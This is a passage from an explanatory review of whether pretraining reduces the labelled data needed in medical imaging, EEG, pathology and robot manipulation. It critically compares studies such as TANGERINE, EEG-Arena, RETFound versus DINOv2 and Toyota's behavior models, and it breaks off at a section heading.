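The match at 128 examples also depended on continued pretraining with the hospital's own unlabelled records, much as ULMFiT's largest savings depended on unlabelled text. When labels were few, the Stanford model beat boosting by an average of 19% with that step and 13% without it, so a hospital that can't do this pretraining still gets much of the benefit.

Guo and colleagues also measured how many patients' records continued pretraining needs. They pretrained models of the same design from scratch on each hospital's data, then continued pretraining the Stanford model on smaller and smaller shares of that data. With 10% of the Toronto patients or 40% of the Boston ones, the adapted Stanford model did not differ significantly from the local model trained on all of them. They therefore claim that sharing weights reduces the number of patients needed for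 pretraining by 60 to 90%. Continued pretraining was also 70% faster than pretraining from scratch in Toronto and 58% faster in Boston.

Both shares come to about 100,000 patients, which many hospitals don't have. Finding no significant difference across eight outcomes is also weaker evidence than showing that the two models are equally good.

### Chest scans and the labels that remain

Labels cost more when radiologists have to provide them. *A computationally frugal, open-source chest CT foundation model for thoracic disease detection* (McConnell, Vasudev and colleagues, 2026) describes TANGERINE, a model pretrained on more than 98,000 three-dimensional chest scans. It learned by filling in scans that had three-quarters of their blocks removed. The team then fine-tuned it with 100%, 40% and 10% of the training labels for several diseases.

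The most impressive result was for interstitial lung abnormalities, subtle changes that can be an early stage of chronic lung disease. Two radiologists had labelled 920 scans, of which about 460 were for training. Trained on a tenth of those, about 46 scans, TANGERINE outperformed every model it was compared with, even when they were trained on all 460. On lung cancer in the same screening programme, it needed 40% of the labels to match a specialised cancer model trained on all of them.

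Most of those competing models, including the cancer model, were also pretrained. Beating them with fewer labels shows that one kind of pretraining is better than another, but it is little evidence of how much pretraining saves. The team also compared TANGERINE with a model that Google had pretrained on more than 650,000 scans. They could make this comparison only on public datasets, because data-sharing restrictions prevented them from using the screening programme's scans. The results show no steady trend. On a set of 17 chest findings, the two models were level with 10% of the labels, TANGERINE was behind with 40%, and they were level again with all of them.

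But the team also trained a ResNet-50 and a copy of TANGERINE's own network from random weights. On the lung abnormalities, TANGERINE with 46 scans beat every rival, including the copy trained on 460, so pretraining reduced the number of labelled scans needed by at least a factor of ten. Setting the copy's 312 million weights from 460 scans was difficult. McConnell and colleagues saw weaker models keep improving on the training scans while their validation results stayed flat or got worse, much as the COCO detector did with 1,000 images. They did not include a small model designed for so little data.

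TANGERINE's pretraining had also included other, unlabelled scans from the same screening programme. The reported confidence intervals reflect only differences between five training runs of each model, not the uncertainty from testing on few patients. Two of the study's cancer test sets contained just 18 cancers each.

The tenfold saving shrinks when the count includes validation and test labels. If those sets stay at full size, they still need about 460 labelled scans, in addition to the 46 for training. The radiologists would label about 506 scans instead of 920, a saving of 45%.

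### A benchmark where the gain grew

Brain recordings gave the opposite result. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers use it to identify sleep stages, detect seizures, and let people control a computer by imagining a movement (motor imagery).

*Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, September 2026) introduces EEG-Arena, a benchmark covering 30 foundation models and 25 supervised baselines on 57 tasks. The researchers fine-tuned ten pretrained models and compared each with a matched model trained from scratch, using 2%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the training labels. Pretraining raised the average score by 0.4 percentage points with 2% of the labels and by 8.2 points with all of them. With 25% or more of the labels, all ten models benefited from pretraining.

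The benchmark's other results mostly favour pretraining. The foundation models outranked the supervised baselines on most tasks. The team also pretrained one design, REVE-base, on different amounts of data, from 600 to 30,000 hours of recordings. More hours gave better results, adding 6.7 points when the test recordings came from people in the training data and 4.2 when they came from new people. Larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones. Models that accept any arrangement of electrodes generally did better than those that need a fixed one.

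Chen and colleagues think pretraining gives the networks general knowledge of EEG, and that the networks need enough labels to connect this knowledge to a particular task. That is plausible, but other explanations fit the same numbers.

#### Scores at chance

EEG tasks are hard, and in the benchmark's detailed results several runs with 2 to 10% of the labels score exactly at chance. If both versions of a network score at chance, the gap between them is zero whatever the pretrained one has learned. Short training could make this worse. If every run made the same number of passes through its data, a network with 2% of the labels got about a fiftieth of the usual weight updates, which may be too few for either version to learn much.

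If enough labels eventually let the from-scratch network catch up, the accuracy gap has to be small at both extremes, because both networks perform near chance with almost no labels and well with unlimited labels. In between, the gap rises and then falls, as it did on COCO. The EEG results could lie on the rising half of such a curve, and the retinal photograph results of Raghu and colleagues on the falling half. The number of labels saved could be shrinking throughout. On COCO, the multiplier fell from about 3.5 to 1.5 over the same range in which the accuracy gap grew.

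This explanation holds only if even the full EEG datasets are too small for these networks to train well from scratch. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) offers some support. Six EEG foundation-model designs trained from random weights had balanced accuracies between 0.475 and 0.730, averaged over five datasets, while EEGNet, a compact network designed for EEG, reached 0.735. Part of the 8.2 points may therefore come from poor results in the matched runs.

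The from-scratch runs may also have stopped too early, as happened on COCO, where longer training erased a 3.5-point gap. Stopping early would explain the large gain from pretraining with all the labels, but not why the gain was so small with few labels.

#### Fine-tuning with too few labels

A small number of labels may be too few to adjust millions of weights well. If so, the pretrained model already had the useful features when 2% of the labels were used, but fine-tuning failed to use them. Results with the features frozen can partly test this explanation.

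In *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models*, Maye-Lasserre, Nguyen and Simidjievski (2026) froze 23 pretrained EEG networks and compared each with an untrained copy on 34 datasets. They measured performance with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect result. Pretraining raised kappa by 0.162 on sleep staging and 0.105 on clinical tasks, but by only 0.029 on motor imagery and not at all on event-related potentials, which are brief brain responses to a sight or sound.

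On sleep and clinical tasks, pretrained features are useful even when the labels train only a small classifier and leave the network unchanged. A problem in fine-tuning is plausible because these features exist before fine-tuning starts. But these results used each dataset's full set of labels, so they don't show how few labels the classifier would need. The average gain in EEG-Arena may also mix tasks where pretraining helps with tasks where it doesn't.

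Maye-Lasserre and colleagues also fine-tuned REVE-base using all their labels. Fine-tuning raised the pretrained version's score by 0.05 and the randomly initialised version's by 0.06, leaving the gap roughly unchanged. They found no sign that pretrained weights made the network better at using labels, which is Chen and colleagues' explanation for the growing gain. But this test covered only one model at one label budget, with at most 6,000 short recordings per dataset.

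The same study gives reason for caution about the size of any EEG gain. The average gain from pretraining fell from 0.070 to 0.002 when both the pretrained and the untrained networks also received standard hand-designed features, such as the strength of the signal at each frequency, which need no pretraining or labels. EEGNet, trained from scratch on the same recordings, scored 0.41 on motor imagery, compared with 0.10 for the frozen pretrained networks, and led even on sleep staging, by 0.53 to 0.43. Fine-tuned REVE-base did not beat EEGNet on motor imagery or event-related potentials either. This conflicts with the rankings in EEG-Arena, where REVE-base was one of the best models. Different datasets and training procedures may explain the conflict, but neither study resolves it.

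### How to test it

A few very large datasets would be more useful here than many small ones. Researchers could start with about ten labelled examples per class and keep doubling that number until the from-scratch network stops improving. At each size, they would train the pretrained model (both frozen and fine-tuned), the matched from-scratch network and a small tuned model until each one's validation score levels off, then compare them.

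Studies should report the number of labels, since a percentage alone doesn't show whether 2% means ten recordings or ten thousand. They should also give the number of positive cases, the number of people screened to find them, and the number of labels used for validation, which should shrink along with the training set. Each training-set size should be tested with many random samples, because one lucky set of 20 examples can change the result.

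Such a test could distinguish between the explanations for the EEG result. If scores at chance are responsible, the accuracy gap should grow, peak and then close as labels are added. If fine-tuning is responsible, the frozen model should show a clear gain at the small dataset sizes where the fine-tuned model shows none. If the gap is still widening after the from-scratch network has levelled off, pretraining provides something that more task labels cannot, and the usual expectation that the advantage shrinks is wrong for EEG.

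## Whether the pretraining data must resemble the new task

Pretraining data can resemble a new task in some ways and differ from it in others. A colour photograph of the retina (a fundus photograph) and a holiday snapshot come from similar sensors but show different things. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) also images the retina, but with a different kind of sensor, which uses reflected light to build a grey cross-section of the tissue. Two sets of fundus photographs can match in sensor and subject but have different labels, for example when one set is labelled with the stage of an eye disease and the other with whether the patient later had a stroke. The patients may also differ in age or in how ill they are.

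Transfer tends to be easier from a demanding task to a simple one than the reverse. Suppose one network learns to sort fundus photographs into five stages of diabetic retinopathy, and another learns only to tell diseased eyes from healthy ones. The five-stage network has to keep the details that separate the stages, and its classifications already distinguish diseased eyes from healthy ones. The other network can discard those details, so its features may be little use for staging.

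### Negative transfer

Strictly, negative transfer means that a pretrained model does worse than a matched model trained from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues observed this in small language models that had "ossified". Specialised pretraining can also do milder harm by leaving a model worse than general pretraining would have.

Pulvirenti, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *When Specialization Helps (and Hurts)*, found a case of this milder harm. They fine-tuned six pretrained models on three tasks involving retinal angiograms, images in which a dye makes the blood vessels visible. Some had been pretrained on everyday photographs and others on fundus photographs, which ought to be the better preparation because they show the same organ as angiograms.

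Pretraining on fundus photographs helped models analyse angiograms when the developers used DINOv2, a method that trains one copy of a network to match the outputs of another. It hurt performance when they used masked autoencoding, which hides most of each image and trains the network to fill it in. The models trained by masked autoencoding spread their attention across the angiograms in nearly the same way whatever the image showed. Pulvirenti and colleagues call this overspecialisation, meaning that the network had become so good at reconstructing fundus photographs that its features no longer distinguished much else.

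### Predicting transfer before training

Developers would save work if they could measure in advance how well a model will transfer. One approach is to compare the pretraining dataset with the new one. *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (Singh, Hess and Vanschoren, 2025) says that such comparisons usually take a lot of computation and become unreliable when the datasets are very different, which is when developers most need an estimate. They also require the pretraining data, which many developers can't get.

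Most newer measures need only the pretrained model. They run labelled examples from the new task through the frozen network and calculate how well its features fit the labels. LogME, for instance, estimates how probable the labels are if a simple linear model connects them to the features. Researchers then check whether the measure ranks a set of models in the same order as their accuracy after fine-tuning. The usual yardstick is Kendall's tau:

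τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Four models form six pairs, so a measure that orders five pairs correctly and one incorrectly has a τ of (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A perfect ranking has a τ of 1, and a random ranking averages 0.

Singh and colleagues tested six measures on the standard benchmark of 11 image networks, using a version of τ that gives the best networks more weight. LogME did best, averaging 0.57 over six datasets. The team then used one fixed ranking, based mainly on network size, for every dataset, and it averaged 0.91. Much of the measures' reputation came from ranking big networks above small ones. When the team removed the larger versions of each design, leaving seven networks, every measure fell below 0.6 on four of the six datasets.

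The size of a score difference is also a poor guide to the size of the accuracy gap. On a set of pet photographs, a LogME difference of 0.09 could correspond to an accuracy gap of 0.5 or 2.5 points. *Benchmarking Transferability* (2025) adds that the measures can become unreliable when the pretraining data is unlike ImageNet, and that most of them assume full fine-tuning.

Newer measures may do better. *Occam's model* (2025), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, reported two measures that raised τ by up to 32% over the best previous ones. But a 32% improvement on LogME's 0.57 would give only about 0.75, well short of the fixed ranking. A developer with a few candidate models is better off fine-tuning each on some of the task's data.

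### RETFound's original claim

Retinal imaging is the best field for testing whether resemblance matters, because researchers have trained models on the same kinds of task starting from random weights, weights pretrained on everyday photographs, and weights pretrained on retinal images. The best-known retinal model is RETFound, a vision transformer with about 300 million weights that Zhou, Chia and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images*. They pretrained it on 1.4 million ImageNet photographs, then on 904,170 fundus photographs using masked autoencoding, with three-quarters of each image hidden. They trained a separate version on 736,442 OCT scans. Most of the retinal images came from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London.

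Zhou and colleagues compared RETFound with three copies of the same network that differed only in their pretraining. One was pretrained on 14 million labelled everyday photographs, one on the 1.4 million ImageNet photographs without labels, and one on retinal images alone. RETFound generally performed best. In predicting which patients' second eye would develop wet macular degeneration within a year, it had an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.830 for the copy pretrained on labelled photographs.

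The second-place results are more informative about resemblance. On eye diseases, the copy trained on labelled everyday photographs came second. When the models had to predict heart attacks, heart failure, stroke and Parkinson's disease three years ahead from a picture of the eye, the copy trained only on retinal images came second. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a network trained on everyday photographs learns to find lines, curves and edges, which is enough to outline a haemorrhage. The retinal signs of future heart disease are subtler, so the network needs to have learned what a normal retina looks like.

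The models probably based those predictions partly on age. When the healthy patients were on average 5.3 years younger than those who had heart attacks, a formula using only the patient's age reached an AUROC of 0.63, better than both networks pretrained only on everyday photographs. RETFound's score stayed stable when the team narrowed the age gap, so it had learned more than age.

The saving in labels also varied by task. With 10% of the training labels, RETFound beat the other copies on heart failure and heart attacks. On two retinopathy datasets, it needed 45% and 50% of the labels to match them. The paper doesn't test training from random weights, so these savings are relative to other kinds of pretraining.

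### The comparison with DINOv2

In 2023, RETFound's largest rival had been trained on 14 million photographs. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Is an Ultra Large Natural Image-Based Foundation Model Superior*, compared RETFound with a stronger general model, Meta's DINOv2, trained on 142 million everyday photographs. They repeated RETFound's original fine-tuning procedure with three sizes of DINOv2, the largest of which has as many weights as RETFound. The table gives AUROC for RETFound and for a DINOv2 model that beat it or came closest.

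| Task | DINOv2 | RETFound |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy, APTOS | 0.952 | 0.944 |
| Diabetic retinopathy, MESSIDOR-2 | 0.906 | 0.883 |
| Diabetic retinopathy, IDRiD | 0.850 | 0.823 |
| Glaucoma | 0.958 | 0.940 |
| Several eye diseases, Retina dataset | 0.892 | 0.846 |
| Heart failure within three years | 0.771 | 0.796 |
| Heart attack within three years | 0.711 | 0.732 |
| Stroke within three years | 0.714 | 0.754 |

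The general model did better on eye diseases, while the retinal model did better on diseases elsewhere in the body. The pattern was broadly the same with 10% of the training labels. It also matches the order of the runners-up in the 2023 paper, which makes it more believable.

The result doesn't prove that resemblance is the cause. DINOv2 was pretrained on about 60 times as many images as RETFound and with a different method, so either difference could explain its wins. RETFound had an advantage on the systemic diseases because those patients came from Moorfields, the hospital that supplied most of its pretraining images. It kept its lead on patients from UK Biobank, a national research collection, but the scores there were low, between 0.586 and 0.674. The margins are also less certain than the paper's very small p-values suggest. For heart attacks, RETFound's 95% interval (0.663 to 0.805)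 largely overlaps DINOv2's (0.638 to 0.784).

### Four tasks, with runs from random weights

Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?*, added the missing runs from random weights. They compared RETFound with general models, some with less than a tenth of its weights, on four tasks. The study appeared in a journal as *Compact vision models match domain-specific foundation models* (2026). The table gives accuracy in percent. The figures for random weights and for pretrained networks are averages over all the networks of each kind, and the share of errors removed is calculated from them.

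| Task (images) | Random weights | Pretrained | Errors removed | Best small general model | Best RETFound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCT scans, eight classes (24,000) | 91.8 | 96.9 | 63% | 97.96 | 97.29 |
| Macular edema (2,264) | 87.4 | 98.1 | 85% | 99.24 | 99.06 |
| Glaucoma (114,381) | 81.5 | 90.7 | 49% | 93.19 | 92.57 |
| Retinopathy, five stages (143,669) | 48.7 | 67.1 | 36% | 69.61 | 71.15 |

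Pretraining of some kind added 5 to 18 points. The small general models were pretrained only on ImageNet photographs, yet RETFound beat them on just one task, staging diabetic retinopathy, by 1.54 points. On macular edema, the two differed by about one photograph. *Detection of Disease Features on Retinal OCT Scans Using RETFound* also reports that RETFound did about as well as an ordinary ResNet-50 at finding signs of disease in OCT scans.

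The table gives little support for Isztl and colleagues' suggestion that ImageNet features suit colour photographs better than grey cross-sections. They made it after noticing that pretraining added less on OCT scans than on fundus photographs. But networks trained from random weights already classified 91.8% of the OCT scans correctly, so pretraining could add at most 8.2 points. It removed 63% of those networks' errors, a larger share than on glaucoma or retinopathy.

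The 18-point gain on retinopathy is also surprising because Raghu and colleagues found that pretraining gave almost no gain on a similar task with about 250,000 photographs. Part of the average gain reflects weak runs by the networks that Isztl and colleagues trained from random weights. Most of these networks were transformers, which depend more on pretraining than convolutional networks do. On macular edema, one transformer gained 20 points from pretraining, while a convolutional network gained 4. The team also deliberately avoided random crops and flips of the training images, which would have made memorisation harder.

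RETFound's win is also uncertain. The team trained each network once and reported its best validation accuracy, so nobody knows how much the 1.54-point margin would vary in a second run. The winning model was RETFound-DINOv2, a newer version of RETFound that starts from DINOv2's weights and continues training on retinal images. This may be why retinal pretraining won here, while the original RETFound lost to DINOv2 on the retinopathy datasets in the study by Hou and colleagues.

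### London and Shanghai

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) came nearest to a controlled test of how closely the patients in the pretraining data need to match those in the new task. In *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models*, they pretrained two models in exactly the same way on 904,170 fundus photographs each, one set from Moorfields in London and the other from a diabetes screening programme in Shanghai. The two sets were taken with different cameras. The London patients were ethnically mixed, averaged 69 years of age and had more disease, while the Shanghai patients were all Chinese and averaged 47.

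On tasks with Shanghai patients, the two models performed similarly in every comparison. On tasks with London patients, the London model was significantly better in 3 of 12 comparisons, all 3 of them about stroke. The London model therefore transferred to Shanghai patients better than the Shanghai model transferred to London patients. The London set had more than twice the rate of stroke and many more old people, so it may have contained most of the patterns in the Shanghai set, plus others that the Shanghai set mostly lacked. The paper doesn't test that explanation.

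Ethnicity and sex made little difference, but age did. Only 1.5% of the London set was under 40, compared with 28% of the Shanghai set. In one test of retinopathy detection with frozen features, the Shanghai model's AUROC was 0.073 higher than the London model's for patients under 40 and 0.047 lower for those over 70. Adding artificial images for the missing ages narrowed the gap. An average over all patients can therefore hide a mismatch that affects one group.

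### Pathology

Pathologists diagnose cancer by looking at thin slices of stained tissue under a microscope. In *Sample‐Efficient Transfer Learning for Histopathological Detection of HNSCC*, Nicke, Michelsen and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of one network on slides from 112 patients with head and neck cancer. One version had ImageNet weights, and the other, Tissue Concepts, had trained on many kinds of labelled medical image, none of them showing this cancer. The team froze both networks and trained a random forest on their features to tell small patches of tumour from other tissue.

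Tissue Concepts passed an average AUROC of 0.90 with 10 patients in the training set, while ImageNet features reached 0.87 with 50. The difference in training data was much larger in a second experiment, which drew patches from the whole collection. Tissue Concepts scored 0.70 with a single training patch of each kind, while ImageNet features scored 0.67 with 4,096 of each.

The way the team calculated the score may have narrowed the gap in the first experiment. They ranked each patient's patches only against one another and then averaged over patients, so differences in staining or scanners between patients couldn't affect the ranking. Labelling ten patients is also more work than it sounds, because the collection has about 300 patches per patient, which gave the classifier roughly 3,000 to learn from, and experts had to outline the tumour on every slide that had one.

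The choice of patients matters too. When the team trained the classifier on tumours from one part of the head and neck and tested it on another, balanced accuracy averaged 0.83 on the base of the tongue but only 0.59 on the lip (guessing would score 0.5). Ten patients with cancer of the larynx would probably not be enough for a system that also has to recognise cancer of the lip.

Evidence from other pathology studies is mixed. *Domain-Specific Foundation Model Improves AI-Based Analysis of Neuropathology* (2025) reports that NeuroFM, a model pretrained on brain tissue, outperformed general pathology models on brain tasks, so resemblance can matter even within pathology. Wu and Papież (2025), in *Rethinking Foundation Models for Medical Image Classification*, suggest that resemblance is not always needed. They tested 12 general models on 12 medical datasets, including PathMNIST, a set of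 colon tissue images. On PathMNIST, the frozen features of DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, reached an AUROC of 0.998, which leaves a medical model almost no room to do better.

Wu and Papież also found that their general models mostly outscored three models pretrained on medical data. On skin lesions, DINOv2 was right 92.0% of the time, compared with 86.6% for the best medical model. But they took the medical models' scores from another team's paper, so differences in training procedure may account for part of the gap. On breast ultrasound, one general model scored 91.7% with Wu and Papież's settings and 83.8% in an earlier study. These results don't directly repeat the head-and-neck comparison on a larger scale, which would require testing a pathology model and a strong general model on the same slides, each both frozen and fine-tuned.

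### Why the two fields may differ

The images themselves are one likely reason. Many signs of eye disease are distinct spots or patches with a visible edge, and a network that has learned to outline everyday objects can find them. In a patch of tissue, the shape, colour and spacing of hundreds of cells matter, and there is no main object and no top or bottom. Training on ImageNet's categories does little to teach a network about these features of cells. Predicting heart disease from the retina may be more like pathology, because it also depends on subtle patterns.

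The studies also differ in that the retinal comparisons mostly fine-tuned every weight, which lets a general model adjust its features, while Nicke and colleagues kept theirs frozen. When they fine-tuned Tissue Concepts on a different public set of head and neck images, it reached 98.0% accuracy, compared with 98.75% for two earlier methods. Methods in this area typically start from models pretrained on everyday photographs. Freezing can't fully explain the studies' different results, though, because retinal models with frozen features differ much less than the two versions did on tissue patches.

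Two further differences favoured Tissue Concepts. It was compared with a model that had ordinary ImageNet weights, an older and weaker kind of general pretraining than DINOv2. Tissue Concepts had also learned from expert labels on other tumours and tissues, so its pretraining resembled the new task in its labels as well as its images, whereas RETFound's retinal training used no labels. The head-and-neck study is good evidence that medical pretraining can reduce the number of labels needed, but it can't separate the benefit of pretraining on tissue images from the benefit of pretraining on expert labels.

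### Continuing a general model's training on local data

Developers can combine general and specialised pretraining. RETFound does this, and in the 2023 tests it did better than both the copy trained on ImageNet alone and the copy trained on retinas alone. *Foundation models in ophthalmology* describes an earlier example, Google's REMEDIS, which was trained on 300 million labelled everyday photographs and then on unlabelled fundus photographs. To detect macular edema at a new site, it needed 93% fewer labels than a fully supervised approach. This figure covers both training steps, so it doesn't show how much the retinal step contributed.

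*Generalist versus Specialist Vision Foundation Models for Ocular Disease and Oculomics* (Zhou, Nderitu and colleagues, 2025) is a newer comparison across ten retinal tasks. The table gives average AUROC after fine-tuning.

| Model | Pretraining | All labels | 10% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RETFound-DINOv2 | DINOv2, then 904,000 retinal images | 0.830 | 0.720 |
| DINOv3-large | 1.7 billion everyday photographs | 0.816 | 0.728 |
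| RETFound, original | ImageNet, then 904,000 retinal images | 0.809 | 0.701 |
| DINOv2-giant | 142 million everyday photographs | 0.800 | 0.705 |

RETFound-DINOv2 scored highest with all the labels, but only by 0.014, and DINOv3 was slightly ahead with 10% of them. Continued pretraining therefore raised the final score a little here, but didn't clearly reduce the number of labels needed. The two versions of RETFound trained on the same number of retinal images, yet their scores differ by 0.021, more than the gap between the best retinal model and the best general one. The pretraining method thus mattered at least as much as the data's closer resemblance to the task. The original RETFound also seems to have the problem that Pulvirenti and colleagues found. Its features for any two retinas had an average similarity of 0.975 out of 1, which gives a classifier little information for telling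 them apart. The average for RETFound-DINOv2 was 0.798.

DINOv2-large, the network from which RETFound-DINOv2 started, scored 0.731 with all the labels. This suggests that continued pretraining raised AUROC by almost 0.1, but the comparison is doubtful because DINOv2-small scored higher than DINOv2-large, and the largest DINOv3 network in the study scored only 0.605. The shared fine-tuning settings may have suited some networks badly. The peak learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, was 50 times the value that Wu and Papież found best for most vision transformers. With frozen features, which bad fine-tuning can't damage, all four models in the table scored between 0.761 and 0.787, and RETFound-DINOv2 was still the best.

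Pretraining the original RETFound took two weeks on eight high-end graphics processors, whereas fine-tuning it on 1,000 images takes about 1.2 hours on one small processor. A clinic that wants to detect a clearly visible disease has little reason to pretrain further, since a small ImageNet model or a downloaded retinal one will probably be good enough. Continued pretraining makes more sense when the signs are subtle, when the clinic's patients differ from the model's in a way that matters (such as age), and when the clinic has a great many unlabelled images and several tasks that would use the resulting model. Results from other kinds of data fit this advice. Continued pretraining helped hospitals in Toronto and Boston with around 100,000 patients' records, and it improved the language models of Gururangan and colleagues by 12 points on one task but not at all on another.

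### Separating resemblance from scale

Every comparison between RETFound and DINOv2 mixes the effect of image type with at least the effect of dataset size, because the general model always has far more images. The 2023 paper comes closest to separating the two. It used the same network and training method on 1.4 million everyday photographs and on the smaller retinal set, and the retinal set gave better results on systemic diseases. But it tested only one number of photographs, so it can't show whether 100 times as many would have closed the gap.

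A proper test would pretrain the same network from random weights, using the same method and number of steps, on everyday photographs, retinal photographs and an equal mixture of the two. Each type of pretraining set would come in sizes of 100,000, 1 million, 10 million and 100 million images, giving 12 pretrained models. The researchers would also train a matched model from scratch for each task. They would test every model, frozen and fine-tuned, on detecting visible eye diseases, staging retinopathy and predicting stroke and heart failure. They would vary the number of labels and use patients from hospitals that had contributed no pretraining images.

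Researchers comparing retinal with everyday images for pretraining should count patients as well as images. The Moorfields photographs used to pretrain the original RETFound came from 37,401 people, about 22 photographs each, so a million retinal images may contain much less variety than a million everyday ones. One arm of the experiment could keep the number of images fixed but draw them from more people.

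Until recently, nobody had enough retinal images for pretraining at the largest scale. RETFound-Green, a cheaper successor to RETFound, was trained on only 75,000. But Moorfields Eye Hospital's *Quest to build the first medical AI foundation model* describes plans to train a model on more than 100 million fundus photographs from over 65 countries, which is close to the size of DINOv2's training set.

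The results would show how many everyday photographs are as useful in pretraining as one retinal photograph for each task. If the two curves meet as the sets grow, enough everyday photographs can replace retinal ones, and eye hospitals can rely on the newest general model. If the gap on stroke is as wide at 100 million images as at 1 million, no realistic number of everyday photographs will make up for the lack of retinal ones.

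## Whether the saving holds for tasks absent from pretraining

Pretraining data can be of the same kind as a new task's data without including the task itself. Robotics is a strict test of whether pretraining still saves anything in that case. Somebody has to perform every training demonstration on a robot, whereas in the hospital study a computer could work out all the labels from existing records. Success is also easy to judge, because anyone can see whether the robot sliced the apple.

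### How a robot learns from demonstrations

Roboticists call the network that controls a robot a policy. It takes in camera images, the current position of the arms and usually a written instruction, and outputs the next movement. It learns from demonstrations to reproduce each recorded movement from the images that came with it.

The Toyota Research Institute's study, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, did this with diffusion, a method that many image generators also use. During training, the computer adds random noise to a recorded movement, and the network learns to predict the noise by reducing this loss:

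loss = ‖ε − f(O, A + ε, k)‖²

Here A is the recorded movement, ε is the noise, O is the sensor readings and the instruction, k indicates how much noise there is, and f is the network. To control the robot, the policy starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time until a usable movement is left. Toyota's policy plans about 1.6 seconds ahead, carries out the first 0.8 seconds, and plans again from new images.

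Mistakes build up in a policy trained to copy demonstrations. A clumsy grasp can leave an object where no demonstration put it, so the network has nothing to copy. Pretraining on many tasks could help because one of them may have included a similar situation. Fine-tuning continues the same training using only demonstrations of the new task.

### The Toyota trials

The Toyota team pretrained its policy on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. About 545 hours came from the team's own collection of 532 tasks, mostly performed by a pair of robot arms at a table, and the rest came from public collections. The team fine-tuned a copy of the policy for each test task and compared each copy with a single-task policy, which had the same design but was trained only on that task's demonstrations.

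The operators running the real-world trials didn't know which policy was controlling the robot, and the policies ran in random order. To give each policy the same starting scene, the operators laid a reference picture over the live camera image and moved the objects until the two matched. Each policy made 50 attempts at each real-world task and about 200 at each simulated one. Even with 50 attempts, a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. The team warns that many robotics papers may be measuring noise because they run too few trials.

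Some trials used conditions like those in the demonstrations. Others used new lighting, textures and camera positions in simulation, and unfamiliar objects or a different robot station in the real world. The table shows how often the pretrained policy had a clearly higher success rate than the single-task one.

| Tasks | Normal conditions | Shifted conditions |
|---|---|---|
| In pretraining, simulated | 3 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
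| In pretraining, real | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| New and short, simulated | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| New and long, simulated | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| New and long, real | 2 of 5 | not reported |

On simulated tasks from the pretraining data, most comparisons in normal conditions showed no clear difference, and the advantage of pretraining became obvious only when conditions changed. On average across tasks, the pretrained policy did better both on tasks from the pretraining data and on new ones.

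The short new tasks were similar to tasks in the pretraining data. In one, the robot moved an avocado from a bowl to a bin, and the pretraining data included the same task with an apple. The long tasks were harder. The real-world ones included coring and slicing an apple, fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle wheel and cleaning a litter box. Policies often failed to finish these tasks, so the team also measured the share of steps completed. On that measure, the pretrained policy was clearly better at four of the five real-world tasks and four of the five simulated ones, and in simulation this held in shifted conditions too.

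To measure the saving in data, the team fine-tuned on only part of each task's demonstrations. On the long simulated tasks, the pretrained policy needed less than 30% of the data to match the single-task policy, a figure interpolated between the amounts tested. On one real task, setting a breakfast tray, it did better with 15% of the demonstrations (about 34) than the single-task policy did with all 229. Overall, the team estimates that pretraining cuts the data needed by a factor of three to five.

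The 195 demonstrations that pretraining saved on the breakfast tray task would take just under ten hours to record at three minutes each, plus the time to reset the scene. That saving on one task would not justify collecting 1,700 hours of pretraining data, so pretraining is worthwhile only when a developer has many tasks or can use weights that somebody else has trained.

Pretraining on a wider range of tasks also helped. The team pretrained versions of the model on a quarter, half and all of its own tasks, and then added the public data. When fine-tuning used 15% of a new task's demonstrations, each increase in pretraining data raised the share of steps completed.

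#### Where pretraining did not help

Without fine-tuning, the pretrained policy was no better on average than the single-task policies, even on tasks from its own pretraining data. On real tasks in normal conditions, it was worse.

On one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the pretrained policy succeeded in only 33.5% of attempts after fine-tuning, compared with 68.5% for the single-task policy. In 89 of its 200 attempts, the robot never moved. Some pretraining demonstrations began with a pause because the operator or the control software was slow to start, and the policy had apparently learned to wait. When the team removed the pauses from the pretraining data, the fine-tuned policies started moving sooner and did much better on the tasks most affected.

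The same problem may explain why pretraining helped a real robot put a kiwi fruit in the centre of a table but didn't help in simulation. The team had only 49 demonstrations of this task. On the real robot, the pretrained policy succeeded in 82% of attempts and the single-task policy in 44%. In simulation, where the pretrained policy often failed to move, the figures were 9% and 13.5%. The pretrained policy also did worse than the single-task policy at stacking plates in shifted conditions, and the team found no clear cause.

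#### The normalisation error and the baseline

After the trials, the team found a mistake in its code. Different robots and recording devices produce numbers with different ranges, so developers rescale each source to a common range, a step called normalisation. The code had rescaled some pretraining data using figures from another source. Repeating the real trials would have cost too much, so the team ran a smaller simulated test on tasks from the pretraining data. A corrected policy did about as well as the original in normal conditions and better in shifted ones. The error therefore probably made pretraining look slightly less useful than it is, although the test did not cover fine-tuned policies or new tasks.

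Other choices may have favoured pretraining. The single-task policies trained for more steps than the fine-tuned ones (100,000 instead of 30,000 on real tasks) but at the same learning rate, which was a fifteenth of the rate used in pretraining. A rate that low suits fine-tuning but may be too low for training from scratch. The team left other learning-rate schedules to future work, so the study has a matched from-scratch run but no tuned task-specific baseline. Its statistics also don't account for variation between training runs.

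Even the single-task policies had some pretraining, because both kinds of policy processed camera images with CLIP, a network pretrained on captioned pictures. The saving therefore comes from adding robot demonstrations to a network that already has useful visual features.

### A threefold saving in simulated kitchens

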